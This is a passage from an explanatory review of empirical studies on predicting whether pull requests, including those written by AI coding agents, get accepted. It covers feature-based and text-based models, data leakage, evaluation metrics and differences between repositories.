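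Maintainers may not be reacting to the warnings themselves. Larger changes collect more warnings, and the pooled counts mix projects whose acceptance rates range from 8% to 92%. The classifiers are better evidence because each was trained on a single project, and they showed no link between warnings and acceptance. But some of the acceptance labels look doubtful, and wrong labels make any real effect harder to detect. The 8% rate is for Spring Boot, a widely used Java framework, and probably reflects maintainers copying changes in by hand, which the researchers acknowledge they could have missed.

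A more basic problem is that PMD applies its own standards, not the team's. Five rules produced two thirds of the warnings. They concern missing comments, comment length, two kinds of variable that could have been marked unchangeable, and code that reaches through one object to use another. Many good Java programmers ignore such rules, and PMD's makers advise users to choose their own set. A team that never follows a rule has no reason to reject a change for breaking it.

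*Learning Natural Coding Conventions* (2014) reports that roughly a third of code reviews contain feedback about conventions. If contributors fix these problems before the merge, a study that compares the final code of accepted and rejected pull requests can miss a preference that reviewers often enforce.

### Similarity to the project's existing code

Hellendoorn, Devanbu and Bacchelli (2015), in *Will they like this?*, compared each change with the code the project already had. For this they used language models, which in 2015 were far simpler than today's. Such a model estimates how likely each next word or symbol is, given those before it. After training on a project's code, it assigns high probabilities to code written in the project's usual way and low ones to unfamiliar code. The usual measure is the average surprise per symbol:

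H = −(1/n) × [log₂ p₁ + log₂ p₂ + … + log₂ pₙ]

Here n is the number of symbols in the change, and each p is the probability that the model gave to the symbol that came next. H is 2 bits if every symbol had a probability of one in four, and 4 bits if every symbol had a probability of one in sixteen. A higher H means the change looks less like the rest of the project.

Hellendoorn and colleagues found that rejected changes were significantly less similar to the project's code than accepted ones. Reviewers were also more likely to examine the less similar changes thoroughly. This standard comes from the project itself and nobody has to write it down, unlike PMD's rules. The study is an early case of a model learning unwritten preferences from a team's code, perhaps including some that maintainers can't define.

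The difference between the two groups is statistically significant but may be too small to predict individual decisions. Unfamiliar code may also come from newcomers, whose requests fail for other reasons. Similarity covers only how code is written, so a change that pulls in a large outside package can look exactly like the rest of the small-device library and still be unwelcome.

### What developers mean by quality

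Surveys and measurements disagree partly because maintainers mean different things by "quality". In the 2015 survey, as Lenarduzzi and colleagues summarise it, maintainers took the word to mean conformance, good documentation or the contributor's reputation, which describes the author rather than the code.

*Studying Pull Request Merges* (Kononenko, Rose and colleagues, 2018) examined Active Merchant, a commercial project developed by the e-commerce company Shopify. It combined a survey of contributors with an analysis of the project's history, looking for factors behind how long pull requests took to merge and whether they were merged. According to Lenarduzzi and colleagues, the developer's experience and affiliation were significant for both. The surveyed developers associated a good pull request with a good description, low complexity and being easy to undo.

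A team at a company may prefer changes it can undo, because a faulty change then does less damage. None of the 46 features in the main model of Zhang and colleagues represents this preference about content. The model's only feature for the description is its length, which accounted for 0.17% of the explained variance and does not measure quality.

### Social ties and gender

Tsay, Dabbish and Herbsleb studied 12,482 GitHub projects in 2014 and measured both social and technical features. According to Dey and Mockus, the study found that an author's association with the repository was one of the most important predictors of acceptance. Pull requests with tests were accepted more often, and heavily discussed ones less often.

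Dey and Mockus left the author's association with the project out of their own model because they suspected that it leaked the outcome. GitHub labels each author's association, for example as a member, and may update the label on old requests when the association changes. In their data, every author with an accepted contribution had some association with the repository. If an author gained the label because the team accepted the request, a model that uses the label is predicting acceptance from a result of acceptance.

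They avoided the leak by measuring whether the repository had accepted anything from the author before the current request. The odds of acceptance were about 2.2 times as high for authors with an earlier success (calculated from their regression), so familiarity was associated with acceptance even without the leak. But this feature ranked well below the request's age and the repository's record in predictive value.

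Other ties between a request's author and the person who closed it had less effect on acceptance. Zhang and colleagues modeled 91,874 requests closed by someone other than the author, and found no significant difference when the author already followed the closer on GitHub or when both lived in the same country. Having the same employer raised the odds of acceptance by 6% per unit and accounted for 0.3% of the explained variance. Companies accepted their own employees' requests more often than outsiders' in the raw data, but most of that gap seems to come from other differences between the two groups.

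No team should want a model to learn gender as a predictor of acceptance. In *Gender Differences and Bias in Open Source* (2017), Terrell, Kofink and colleagues found that projects accepted women's pull requests more often than men's overall, but accepted men's more often among outsiders whose gender was identifiable. Code quality does not easily explain this reversal, which suggests bias against women the maintainers did not know.

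In the main model of Zhang and colleagues, the author's gender accounted for 0.05% of the explained variance. In a second model, of requests closed by someone other than the author, it accounted for 0.54%. Gender could still have a considerable effect on individuals, because a feature that is rare in the data can explain little overall however much it matters to the people who have it. In the second model, the odds of acceptance changed by 7% per unit. If women had written 5% of the requests, for instance, a woman and a man would differ by more than four units, and their odds would differ by about 28%.

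Accept and reject decisions reflect the maintainers' habits as well as their wishes. A model that learns from these decisions would therefore also learn this gap, even though the maintainers might reject it at once if someone pointed it out.

### What author features may stand for

The author's identity can affect acceptance for reasons other than favouritism. An experienced contributor may write better code, and she may also know what the team wants. For example, a long-standing member of the small-device team doesn't propose a large outside package, because she remembers why the team avoids them. Her requests succeed because they respect the size limit, but a model given only her name and record will attribute their success to her standing.

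Hellendoorn and colleagues found some evidence for this kind of learning. More experienced contributors wrote code that matched the project's style more closely. Part of what looks like trust in the author may therefore be conformity that the feature lists don't measure. Zhang and colleagues could not have separated trust from conformity, because an author's past success rate correlated so strongly with core membership that they kept only core membership.

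If this reading is right, author features identify people who understand what the team wants, but not what those people understand. To learn that, a model would have to compare their changes with those of newcomers. Researchers could test how much of the effect is due to trust by hiding authors' names from reviewers, or by following the same person's requests before and after promotion to the core team.

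The small share for content has a similar weakness, since the older studies measured content crudely. Dey and Mockus checked for tests by searching each request's description for the phrase "test code" and a few variations. Requests that included tests without mentioning them counted as having none, which probably explains why the feature had no significant effect. Zhang and colleagues dropped their bug-fix feature because 99.3% of its values were missing. Most of their other content features count lines and files.

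Such counts can mislead. Of the two requests for a new date format in the small-device library, the rejected one might have added one line to the list of dependencies and five lines to call the package, while the accepted one added forty. Judged by size, the rejected request would seem more likely to be accepted, since small changes usually are. A feature that records new dependencies would distinguish the two correctly, and a measurement of the installed library would be even closer to the team's reason. But a researcher has to think of such features first, and the useful ones differ from team to team.

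Modern language models are much less limited to features that someone listed in advance. They can process the changed lines, the description and the surrounding code, and detect, for example, a new dependency. In Kondo and colleagues' test on Go proposals, even GPT-3.5-turbo, now several generations old, predicted modestly more outcomes correctly than giving the same answer every time would have. It used the title and description, and no facts about the author.

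## How accurate the predictors are

A maintainer who wants help with a review queue needs a prediction when a pull request arrives, before anyone has commented on it. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict at that point, using pull requests by people and agents from AIDev. The models used only features available at submission, such as the length of the title and description, the number of lines and files changed, the repository's popularity and main language, the time of day, and a rough label like "fix" or "feature" based on keywords. The features didn't cover the author's record or what the code does.

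The study's best model was a random forest, which combines the results of several hundred decision trees. Each tree sorts requests by a series of questions about their features. The forest reached an F1 of 0.958, barely above the 0.957 reached by always answering "accepted".

### A thousand pull requests

Out of 1,000 typical requests, the forest identifies only three or four of the 82 rejections. The projects in this sample accepted 91.8% of requests, which gives 918 accepted and 82 rejected. The forest's recall was 0.998, so it correctly predicts acceptance for 916 of the 918. Its precision was 0.921, so it predicts acceptance 916 / 0.921 = 995 times in total, and the other 79 predictions are for requests that were rejected.

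Logistic regression had a recall of 0.807 and a precision of 0.936. By the same steps, it predicts acceptance for 741 / 0.936 = 792 requests, of which the projects accepted 741 and rejected 51. It therefore correctly predicts 31 rejections, but it also predicts rejection for 918 − 741 = 177 requests that the projects accepted.

| | Always "accepted" | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
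| F1 | 0.957 | 0.958 | 0.866 |
| AUC | 0.500 | 0.676 | 0.617 |
| Rejections identified, out of 82 | 0 | 3 or 4 | 31 |
| False alarms, out of 918 | 0 | 2 | 177 |

Logistic regression flagged 208 requests, of which the projects rejected 31, or 15%. A random selection of 208 would include about 17 rejected requests. Pansuriya and colleagues also tried a simple rule based on the length of the description and the number of changed files, but it did worse than chance. The projects rejected 18 of the about 303 requests it flagged, while a random selection of the same size would have included 25 rejected requests.

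The forest ranks requests better than logistic regression but finds fewer rejections, mostly because it predicts rejection less readily. To make up for the shortage of rejections, Pansuriya and colleagues trained logistic regression to count one rejection about as much as 11 acceptances. A forest normally predicts whichever outcome it estimates is more likely, and when projects accept 92% of requests, very few look more likely to be rejected than accepted. A maintainer could have the forest flag every request with, say, at least a 15% chance of rejection. It would then find many more rejections but also raise more false alarms.

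The AUC is therefore the more useful number for sorting a queue. At 0.676, the forest ranks an accepted request above a rejected one in about two pairs out of three, a real but modest improvement over the one in two expected from guessing. Pansuriya and colleagues conclude that acceptance can be predicted from early signals, but recommend using the predictions only as an aid to reviewers. Of the two metrics, only the AUC supports that recommendation.

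They also repeated the test with equal numbers of human and agent requests. The AUC fell to 0.609 for the forest and 0.571 for logistic regression. The F1 of logistic regression rose to 0.932, which the researchers describe as a substantial improvement. But its accuracy was 0.873, and a model that always answered "accepted" would get the same F1 and accuracy if 87.3% of requests were accepted. Given these two scores, logistic regression can have correctly predicted at most about 13 rejections per 1,000 requests.

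### Leakage

Some older studies report much higher scores. One cause is leakage, meaning that a model's input includes information that isn't available yet when the prediction is made, such as how long a request stayed open or how many comments it drew.

Dey and Mockus (2020), in *Which Pull Requests Get Accepted and Why?*, measured how much such information matters. They used a random forest with 14 predictors to predict whether a pull request to an npm package would be merged within 30 days. Three of the predictors change after submission: the time a request stays open, the number of discussion comments and the number of comments on the code. Dey and Mockus then retrained the forest without these three, once on requests to thousands of packages and once on requests to Bootstrap, a popular toolkit for building web pages.

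| Data | AUC with all 14 predictors | AUC without the three that change |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to 4,218 packages, split at random | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Requests to Bootstrap, trained on those before 2017 and tested on later ones | 0.94 | 0.77 |

On Bootstrap, the three predictors accounted for more than a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The figures of 0.94 and 0.77 are for Bootstrap alone, though Pansuriya and colleagues cite them as the study's general results. The other 2020 paper by Dey and Mockus also reports an AUC of 0.94, but its model covers many packages and includes time open and both kinds of comment.

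How long a request stays open leaks the outcome especially directly in Dey and Mockus's study. They counted a request as accepted only if the project merged it within 30 days, and they capped time open at 30 days, so a request at the cap has by definition missed the deadline.

Even the figure of 0.77 may reflect some leakage. The remaining predictors include the numbers of commits, files and lines, which the researchers treated as fixed. But they collected the data from GitHub afterwards, when these counts could already include commits that contributors added during review.

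Still, the Bootstrap model was useful. With the 11 remaining predictors, it classified 72% of the later requests correctly, compared with the 58% it would have gotten right by always answering "accepted".

A repository's merge rate can also leak later information if it includes decisions the team made after the request arrived. Those decisions may reflect a change of policy or staff that nobody could have known about at the time. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,262 agent-written fixes meant to make software faster. For each fix, it used the repository's merge rate on other agent requests from before the agent opened the fix.

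### Scores from many teams at once

The gap between 0.89 and 0.77 in the study by Dey and Mockus may have another cause besides leakage. Teams differ greatly in how often they accept work, and a model can score well on mixed data by learning which teams are lenient.

Suppose two teams each receive 100 requests, and one accepts 90 of them while the other accepts 30. A model whose only input is the team will give every request to the lenient team the higher score. The 120 accepted and 80 rejected requests form 9,600 pairs of one accepted and one rejected request. In 90 × 70 = 6,300 pairs, the accepted request went to the lenient team and the rejected one to the strict team, so the model ranks them correctly. In 30 × 10 = 300 pairs, the accepted request went to the strict team and the rejected one to the lenient team, so the model ranks them wrongly. In the other 3,000 pairs, both requests went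 to the same team and get the same score, so each pair counts as half correct. The AUC is (6,300 + 1,500) / 9,600 = 0.81, although the model uses no information about what any request contains. Within either team, its AUC is 0.5.

The 11 predictors in the test on 4,218 packages included the share of earlier requests that the repository had accepted. That share can help a lot when a model compares packages, but much less when every request goes to Bootstrap. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because the Bootstrap model also had to predict requests made after the ones it was trained on.

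Pansuriya and colleagues left out the repository's acceptance rate, but they included its number of stars, number of forks and main language, which together nearly identify it. They also allowed requests from the same repository into both the training and test sets, so the forest could learn from some of a project's decisions and then predict others. Part of its AUC of 0.676 may therefore come from learning which projects are lenient.

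Qi and colleagues also looked for differences within repositories. Acceptance rose from 33% to 84% with the repository's earlier merge rate on other agent requests. They found no clear difference between merged and rejected fixes in the kind of inefficiency addressed, the description, the tests or the measurements. But even within repositories, merged fixes deleted a larger share of the lines they touched (0.26 against 0.15). Maintainers may prefer fixes that simplify the code, or simpler problems may be easier for agents to solve.

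### Predicting from text

Counts of lines and words leave out most of a request's content. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* tested models that use the wording of the title and description. It used 1,130 security-related agent requests, of which projects had merged 695 and rejected 435. It trained the models on 70% of the requests and tested them on the other 339.

The researchers compared three kinds of model. Two models used simple features, such as the agent's identity and the length of the description. Three learned from the text of the training requests: a support vector machine (SVM) that weights individual words, a fast word-based classifier called fastText, and DistilBERT, a small language model. The last, GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose language model from 2024, made predictions from the title and description without being trained on the task. The counts below are calculated from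 the reported precision and recall.

| Model | Accuracy | Rejections identified, out of 130 | False alarms, out of 209 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "accepted" | 62% | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, simple features | 58% | 62 | 73 |
| Random forest, simple features | 61% | 53 | 55 |
| SVM, text | 65% | 94 | 83 |
| fastText, text | 71% | 78 | 48 |
| DistilBERT, text | 64% | 110 | 102 |
| GPT-4o-mini, no examples | 60% | 23 | 29 |
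| GPT-4o-mini, four examples | 54% | 26 | 50 |

The trained text models did better than the models with simple features, but only fastText was clearly more accurate than always giving the same answer. With 339 test requests, the margin of error is about five percentage points.

These models may have partly learned to recognize which agent wrote the text. Codex's security requests had a median description of 42 words, compared with 336 for Copilot and 421 for Claude Code, and projects merged 87% of Codex's requests but only about half of Copilot's and Devin's. Based on each agent's counts and merge rates, a rule that predicted rejection for every Copilot and Devin request would have an F1 of about 0.6 for the class "rejected", close to the text models' 0.61 to 0.64. But fastText was more accurate than this rule, which would be right only about 61% of the time, and that suggests it learned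 something more.

The researchers see these results as a "low signal ceiling", because rejection depends on things the pull request does not contain, such as the project's norms and history. That fits the results, but the models were given only titles and descriptions, not the code. GPT-4o-mini also had no record of the team's decisions, and its four examples came from the whole training set, so they were unlikely to involve the same team. Its poor performance shows that a general idea of a good pull request doesn't predict a particular team's decision, but not how well the model would do after learning from that team's history.

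### Predicting before the code exists

Sayagh (2025), in *What Makes a GitHub Issue Ready for Copilot?*, made the prediction even earlier. A GitHub issue is a written bug report or feature request. A developer can assign it to Copilot, which writes the code and opens a pull request. Sayagh collected 3,180 of these pull requests and had GPT-5-mini rate each issue from 0 to 5 on 32 criteria, such as whether the task was small enough for one change and whether the issue pointed to the relevant files. The model rated each issue three times, and Sayagh used the most common rating.

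A random forest then used these ratings, the length of the issue and its comments, and counts of the project's earlier pull requests to predict whether the project would merge the resulting pull request. It reached a median AUC of 0.72, with a precision of 69.1% and a recall of 77.4%. Its F1 was therefore 0.73, compared with 0.71 for always predicting "accepted" at the 55% acceptance rate that Nakashima and colleagues found for Copilot.

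The lengths and project counts alone gave an AUC of 0.688, so the ratings of the issue's content added only about 0.03. Each group of ratings on its own gave the forest an AUC between 0.52 and 0.59.

A model can predict a decision about code without seeing the code because the issue already states part of what someone wants, and the remaining uncertainty is largely about whether Copilot can deliver it. Moving an issue from the lowest to the highest rating for a narrow, well-defined task was associated with a 13-point rise in the model's estimated chance of a merge. Small tasks are easier for an agent, whatever the team prefers. A predictor like this could therefore help a developer write better issues while learning very little about the team's unwritten preferences.

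### Stronger models on one project

*MathlibPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) tested more capable agents on a single project, Mathlib. Mathlib is a large library of mathematics written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every proof. A contribution can be correct and still fall short of the library's standards for naming, generality or fit with existing material. The study used only versions that had passed the automatic build, so the agents could not succeed by spotting broken code.

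A version counted as "ready" if Mathlib accepted it. The "not ready" versions were 3,687 early versions that contributors revised before acceptance and 799 final versions of pull requests that Mathlib never merged. These labels differ from ordinary accept and reject labels because most of the "not ready" versions belong to changes that Mathlib later accepted.

Codex, running GPT-5.4, and Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, each judged 500 versions of each kind. They could inspect the repository but not its Git history or any review comments. In the condition with the most information, they also received the request's title and description, the results of automatic checks, and summaries of Mathlib's written guidelines.

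Codex correctly identified 92% of the ready versions but only 12% of those that were not ready, with an AUC of 0.61. Claude Code also identified 12% of the versions that were not ready, and its AUC was 0.66. Nearly 44% of its answers were unusable, mostly because it ran out of time or made formatting errors. These answers count as mistakes in the 12% figure but are excluded from the AUC. Extra information hardly helped, and Claude Code's best AUC, 0.69, came when it had only the code and the guidelines.

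Newer models have since replaced both of these. Mathlib's experts did not judge the same versions under the same conditions, so it is unclear how high a score is possible. More importantly for learning from history, the agents received no past decisions. They had to apply stated rules and infer the rest from the existing code. An agent that could study several thousand earlier reviews might do much better.

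### What a score reveals about intent

A model could identify every feature a team does not want and still score poorly. In the study by Ehsani and colleagues, only about 4 in 100 rejections were of features the maintainers did not want. Suppose a model scores those 4 below every accepted request but can't tell the other 96 from accepted ones. It ranks the 4 correctly against every accepted request and the other 96 correctly half the time, for an AUC of 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.5 = 0.52. If all 41 unreviewed rejections also closed because of an unstated objection, and the model identified these too, the AUC would be 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.73.

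A model with an AUC of 0.9 on a record like that must have learned much besides what the team wants, such as which requests fail the tests or which contributors give up.

Inconsistent decisions also limit how well a predictor can score. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three projects review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers would have accepted 68% of them. Some of the disagreement may arise because the maintainers were making hypothetical decisions outside the original discussion. But if maintainers would not repeat about a third of their project's acceptances, a model that has learned their standards well will not match the record perfectly.

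A high score would be better evidence about intent if it came from one team's requests, with authors' names hidden and duplicates and abandoned requests removed. Such a score would suggest that the model had learned a pattern in the changes the team accepts, though it might have learned a rule without the reason behind it.

Comparing two versions of the same change controls for even more, because the author, goal and project stay the same. Xie and colleagues compared the 3,687 early versions with the versions that Mathlib eventually accepted. Two small open models, given the most information, scored the accepted version higher in 51% and 49% of the pairs, counting ties as half, which is about chance. The sample for Codex and Claude Code contained fewer than 15 such pairs, too few for a reliable comparison.

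## Whether predictors carry over to other projects, later periods and AI authors

Most studies so far trained and tested their models on requests from the same projects. A new team, or one that has only just let agents contribute, has too few decisions of its own to train a model and would have to use one trained on other projects. How well that model works depends on whether teams differ only in how often they accept changes or also in which changes they accept.

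### Offsets and weights

The main regression of Zhang and colleagues gave each project its own starting odds, but gave every project the same weight for each feature. A fuller version lets the weights vary too:

log(p / (1 − p)) = (b₀ + uⱼ) + (b₁ + v₁ⱼ)x₁ + (b₂ + v₂ⱼ)x₂ + …

Here p is the chance that team j accepts a request, and each x is a feature of the request. The b terms describe an average team. The offset uⱼ raises or lowers the odds of acceptance by the same factor for every request to team j. Each v is the difference between team j's weight for a feature and the average team's weight.

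Suppose the only feature is whether a request adds a dependency. Three teams might then have these acceptance rates:

| Team | No new dependency | New dependency |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 80% | 67% |
| Strict team with the average weight | 50% | 33% |
| Small-device team with the average offset | 80% | 17% |

For the first two teams, a new dependency halves the odds of acceptance. The strict team accepts fewer requests of every kind, but a model would rank any two requests in the same order for both teams. For the small-device team, a new dependency divides the odds by 20, because the team wants a small library.

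Only a difference in weights is evidence that a team has its own criteria. An offset may come from a shortage of reviewers or a run of weak submissions, and it doesn't help a model rank two requests to the same team. Even an unusual weight isn't conclusive, because a gap in the team's test service could produce one.

### How much repositories differ in strictness

Russo estimated the size of the offsets, after accounting for measured facts about the requests and the repositories. He reports an intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the remaining variation that lies between repositories:

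ICC = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ² is the variance of the offsets, and σ² is the variance among requests to the same repository.

Russo's example uses waiting times. One repository takes 1, 2 and 4 hours to close its three requests, while another takes 20, 40 and 80. In both, the longest wait is four times the shortest, so the waits are equally spread out on a logarithmic scale. The typical waits differ by a factor of twenty, so most of the variation is between the repositories, and the ICC is about 0.9. If the waits in each repository spanned a factor of fifty around the same typical values, the ICC would fall to about 0.5, although the repositories would differ as much as before. Because a high ICC can mean either that repositories differ a lot or that requests within each repository have similar outcomes, Russo also compares the variances.

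For a yes-or-no outcome such as rejection, the model represents each decision as the result of an underlying continuous tendency and sets σ² to π²/3, about 3.29. Russo compared 10,623 agent requests with 36,102 human requests in 280 repositories that had each resolved at least ten of both kinds. The last two rows below are calculated from his variances for a typical repository that rejects 20% of requests.

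| | Agent requests | Human requests |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the offsets for rejection (τ²) | 1.22 | 0.51 |
| ICC for rejection | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Rejection rate, repository one standard deviation stricter | 43% | 34% |
| Rejection rate, repository one standard deviation more lenient | 8% | 11% |

The variance of the repository offsets is 2.39 times as large for agent requests as for people's (95% confidence interval 1.71 to 3.47). The share of variation in waiting times that lies between repositories is also larger for agents (ICC 0.30) than for people (ICC 0.17). Knowing the repository therefore helps more in predicting how an agent's request will fare than how a person's will. Still, 73% of the variation in whether agent requests are rejected lies within repositories.

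Maintainers' attitudes to agents may explain only part of the difference. Of the 392 repositories in Russo's main analysis of agents' waiting times, 285 had received requests from only one of the five agents. Acceptance rates for Codex and Copilot differ so much that a repository using Codex will look lenient and one using Copilot will look strict, even if their maintainers are equally strict. The comparison with human requests could not correct for this, because those requests don't come from an agent.

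Developers may also launch agents in repositories they control and then merge the results. Owners and members launched 43.8% of the agent pull requests and wrote 27.8% of the human ones. But the launcher's relation to the repository accounted for only 10% of the variance between repositories in how often agent requests were rejected.

Russo also ran the comparison on the number of changed lines, which the author determines before review. Repositories again differed more for agents than for people, with an ICC 0.10 higher. Some of the difference in outcomes may therefore exist before review, perhaps because teams give their agents different kinds of work.

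### Why project attributes explain so little

These offsets are compatible with the finding of Zhang and colleagues that project attributes account for about 1% of the explained variance. The 1% excludes the offsets and covers only attributes that researchers can look up. Projects can differ a great deal in strictness even if their age and popularity don't predict how strict they are.

Russo's results fit this reading. Repository age and code size explained only 9% of the remaining variance between repositories in the rejection of agent requests.

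Qi and colleagues found that a repository's earlier merge rate on other agent requests was a better predictor than popularity of whether it would accept an agent's performance fix. In their basic model, popular repositories were less likely to accept a fix, with an odds ratio of 0.58 for each unit of the logarithm of their stars. In the full model, which included the earlier merge rate, the odds ratio for stars was 0.98, or practically no effect. The odds of acceptance were 13.7 times as high at a merge rate of 100% as at 0%.

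Two of Copilot's fixes illustrate the difference. Their descriptions had 477 and 480 words and the same numbers of headings and bullet points, and nobody commented on either fix. The first went to a repository that had merged 7 of its 8 other closed agent requests, and the owner merged it after 18 minutes. The second went to a repository that had merged 2 of its 14 others, and it was closed unmerged after seven days. The merged fix also deleted a larger share of the lines it touched, so the repositories' records may not fully explain the different outcomes.

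A model can learn an offset from a few dozen past outcomes without any information about the code. Offsets therefore help predict decisions but give an agent almost no guidance on what to write.

### Do teams weigh the same features differently?

Ahmed (2024), in *Variability in Factors Influencing Pull Request Merge Decisions*, fitted a separate logistic regression to each of 1,100 GitHub projects, which had 841,399 pull requests in total, an average of 765 each. The features' order of importance and the direction of their effects varied between projects. The contributor's experience mattered a lot in many projects but was not statistically significant in others. More commits made a merge more likely in some projects and less likely in others.

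A model that uses one set of weights for all projects can hide such differences. If an extra commit raises the odds of acceptance by 20% in half of the projects and lowers them by about as much in the other half, the model may estimate no effect, which would be wrong for every project.

Some of the variation must be due to chance. Even if the number of commits had no effect in any project, about 55 of 1,100 projects would show a significant effect at the usual 5% level, about half of them in each direction. Where experience has no significant effect, the project may simply have had too few requests to detect one. To show how much the weights really differ between projects, researchers would have to compare their spread with the spread expected from chance alone.

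Neither of these features describes what a change does. The weight for commits could differ between teams because some ask contributors to combine their commits before a merge, while others let them accumulate. A team's weight for commits may therefore reflect its working habits rather than the software it wants.

### Repositories that decide case by case

Qi and colleagues examined a feature closer to the content of a change, the share of changed lines that a fix deletes. They divided repositories into three groups by the share of earlier agent requests each repository had merged by the time the fix arrived.

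| Earlier merge rate on agent requests | Fixes | Accepted | Odds ratio for the deleted-line share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% or less | 165 | 33% | 1.5 to 2.1, not significant |
| 40% to 91% | 521 | 57% | 8.6 |
| Over 91% | 255 | 84% | Unstable |

The odds ratio compares a fix that only deletes lines with one that only adds them. In the middle group, a fix with a 50% chance of acceptance when deletions make up a tenth of its changed lines would have a 70% chance if they made up half.

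Maintainers in the middle group seem to decide case by case, so the properties of a fix can affect the outcome. Some repositories with low merge rates accept almost no work from agents, and a better fix makes little difference there. The most lenient repositories have few rejections to learn from, and many of their merges involve no independent review. The result for the strict group is uncertain, however, because its repositories merged only about 54 fixes, too few to rule out a moderate preference for deletions.

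A model can best estimate how much weight a team gives each predictor when the team's history has a mix of accepted and rejected changes. In logistic regression, each decision contributes information in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of acceptance. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.05 when p is 95%. To estimate a weight equally well, the model would need about five times as many decisions from a team that accepts 95% of changes as from one that accepts half.

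Qi and colleagues also related acceptance to the agent's own record in the repository:

| Requests from the same agent merged before the fix | Accepted |
|---|---|
| None, and the repository was new to the agent | 37% |
| None, although the agent had submitted some | 31% |
| 1 to 4 | 51% |
| 5 to 19 | 58% |
| 20 or more | 70% |

The same pattern would appear even if no repository ever changed, so it doesn't show that maintainers come to trust the agent or that its users learn what the team wants. Suppose one repository merges 90% of an agent's requests, another merges 30%, and each receives 50. The lenient repository reaches 20 merges after about 22 requests, while the strict one would need about 67, more than it receives. All the requests in the bottom row would then come from the lenient repository. To detect learning, researchers would have to follow acceptance over time within the same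 repositories.

### From human to AI authors

Pansuriya and colleagues point out that most older predictors were built on the assumption that people wrote the pull requests. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same features matter for agents' pull requests. They fitted one logistic regression to 6,618 human pull requests from AIDev and another to 33,596 agent pull requests.

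Some predictors changed direction between human and agent authors. Each additional reviewer comment raised the odds of a merge by 2.7% for people but lowered them by 2.8% for agents. The researchers suggest that heavy discussion of an agent's pull request may be a sign that it needs a lot of correction. Results also varied by agent. Each additional commit multiplied the odds of a merge by 2.11 for Copilot and 1.57 for Codex, but lowered them by about 7% for Devin.

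A model trained on people's requests could therefore make wrong predictions about an agent's. However, the human requests came from 818 repositories and the agent requests from 2,807, and the models included no term for each repository's baseline acceptance rate. If repositories where agents' requests get more comments also accept fewer of them, comments will appear to lower the odds of acceptance even if they have no effect within any one repository.

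The models reached high AUCs, 0.88 for people and 0.96 for agents, but leakage probably explains much of this. Their strongest feature was whether the submitter also integrated the request. It multiplied the odds of a merge by 219 for people and by 5,419 for agents, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that closing one's own request lowers the odds. An odds ratio in the thousands usually means that a feature almost reveals the outcome. This would happen if the researchers identified the integrator from the merge record, which rejected requests lack.

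The results for individual agents support this explanation. Copilot and Devin submit through bot accounts, so someone else merges their work and the feature can't reveal the outcome. The prediction models for these two agents had the lowest AUCs, 0.78 and 0.81. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code submit through the developer's own account, and the prediction models for them had AUCs between 0.90 and nearly 1.

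Yoshioka and colleagues did not apply the human model to agent requests, which would test directly whether it carries over.

### Training on one project and testing on another

*Early Prediction for Merged vs Abandoned Code Changes in Modern Code Reviews* (Islam, Ahmed and colleagues, 2019) predates coding agents and directly tests whether a predictor carries over to other projects. It draws on 146,612 changes from LibreOffice, Eclipse and GerritHub, which all use Gerrit, a review tool in which each change ends as merged or abandoned. The researchers trained a separate version of their model, PredCR, on each project using 25 features available at submission, then tested each version on the other two projects. The table shows the AUCs.

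| Trained on | Tested on LibreOffice | Tested on Eclipse | Tested on GerritHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibreOffice | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Eclipse | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| GerritHub | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

When a model was tested on the project it was trained on, it learned from earlier changes and predicted later ones. When it was tested on a different project, it predicted all of that project's changes, so the two kinds of score aren't strictly comparable. All the models tested on a different project did better than guessing, but the results depended heavily on the training project. The model trained on GerritHub ranked Eclipse's changes nearly as well as the model trained on Eclipse, while the one trained on LibreOffice did much worse.

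PredCR mostly carried over facts about people. Within single projects, reviewer features alone gave AUCs of 0.73 to 0.81, while code features alone gave 0.54 to 0.61. Removing the code features from the full model lowered its AUC by less than 0.01. PredCR could not learn that one project's reviewers dislike a certain kind of change, so the test shows little about whether preferences carry over.

Islam and colleagues suggest using a model trained elsewhere while a new project has little data. But their target projects were large and established, and PredCR's inputs included records from the target project, such as an author's earlier merge rate. A new project would not have these records, so PredCR might do worse there. For authors with fewer than ten changes, its AUC within projects was 0.79, compared with 0.85 overall.

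### Training on the past

Tests on later periods also mostly predate agents. Islam and colleagues sorted each project's changes by date and divided them into 11 blocks. They trained on the first block and predicted the second, then trained on the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The average AUC was about 0.82 over the first five predictions and between 0.86 and 0.90 over the last five, depending on the project. Regularly retrained models therefore kept predicting well over time, but because each had more data than the one before, the test doesn't show how quickly a model would lose accuracy without retraining.

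Dey and Mockus tested predictions over a longer period. Their Bootstrap model learned from 6,436 requests made before 2017 and predicted the outcomes of about 2,000 requests made over the next two years. Using the predictors they treated as fixed at submission, it reached the AUC of 0.77 reported earlier. Bootstrap accepted 42% of the training requests and 58% of the later ones.

A general rise in acceptance like this changes the offset. A model that keeps the old offset will give probabilities that are too low, but its ranking of requests, and therefore its AUC, won't be affected. The AUC of 0.77 shows that much of what the model had learned about ranking requests still held. It can't show whether Bootstrap's maintainers still wanted the same things, because the 11 predictors included the author's record and the size of the change but nothing about the change's purpose.

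A predictor's weight can also change over time. In the projects that Zhang and colleagues followed, the advantage of touching recently changed files did not stay constant. After a team changes direction, a model trained on its old decisions may rank new requests wrongly until it has enough recent decisions to learn from.

### What a general predictor learns

A model trained on many teams learns how much weight an average team gives each feature. If its inputs identify the team or include the team's past acceptance rate, it also learns how much more or less often that team accepts changes overall. The average weights may still be useful, because teams probably agree about many things.

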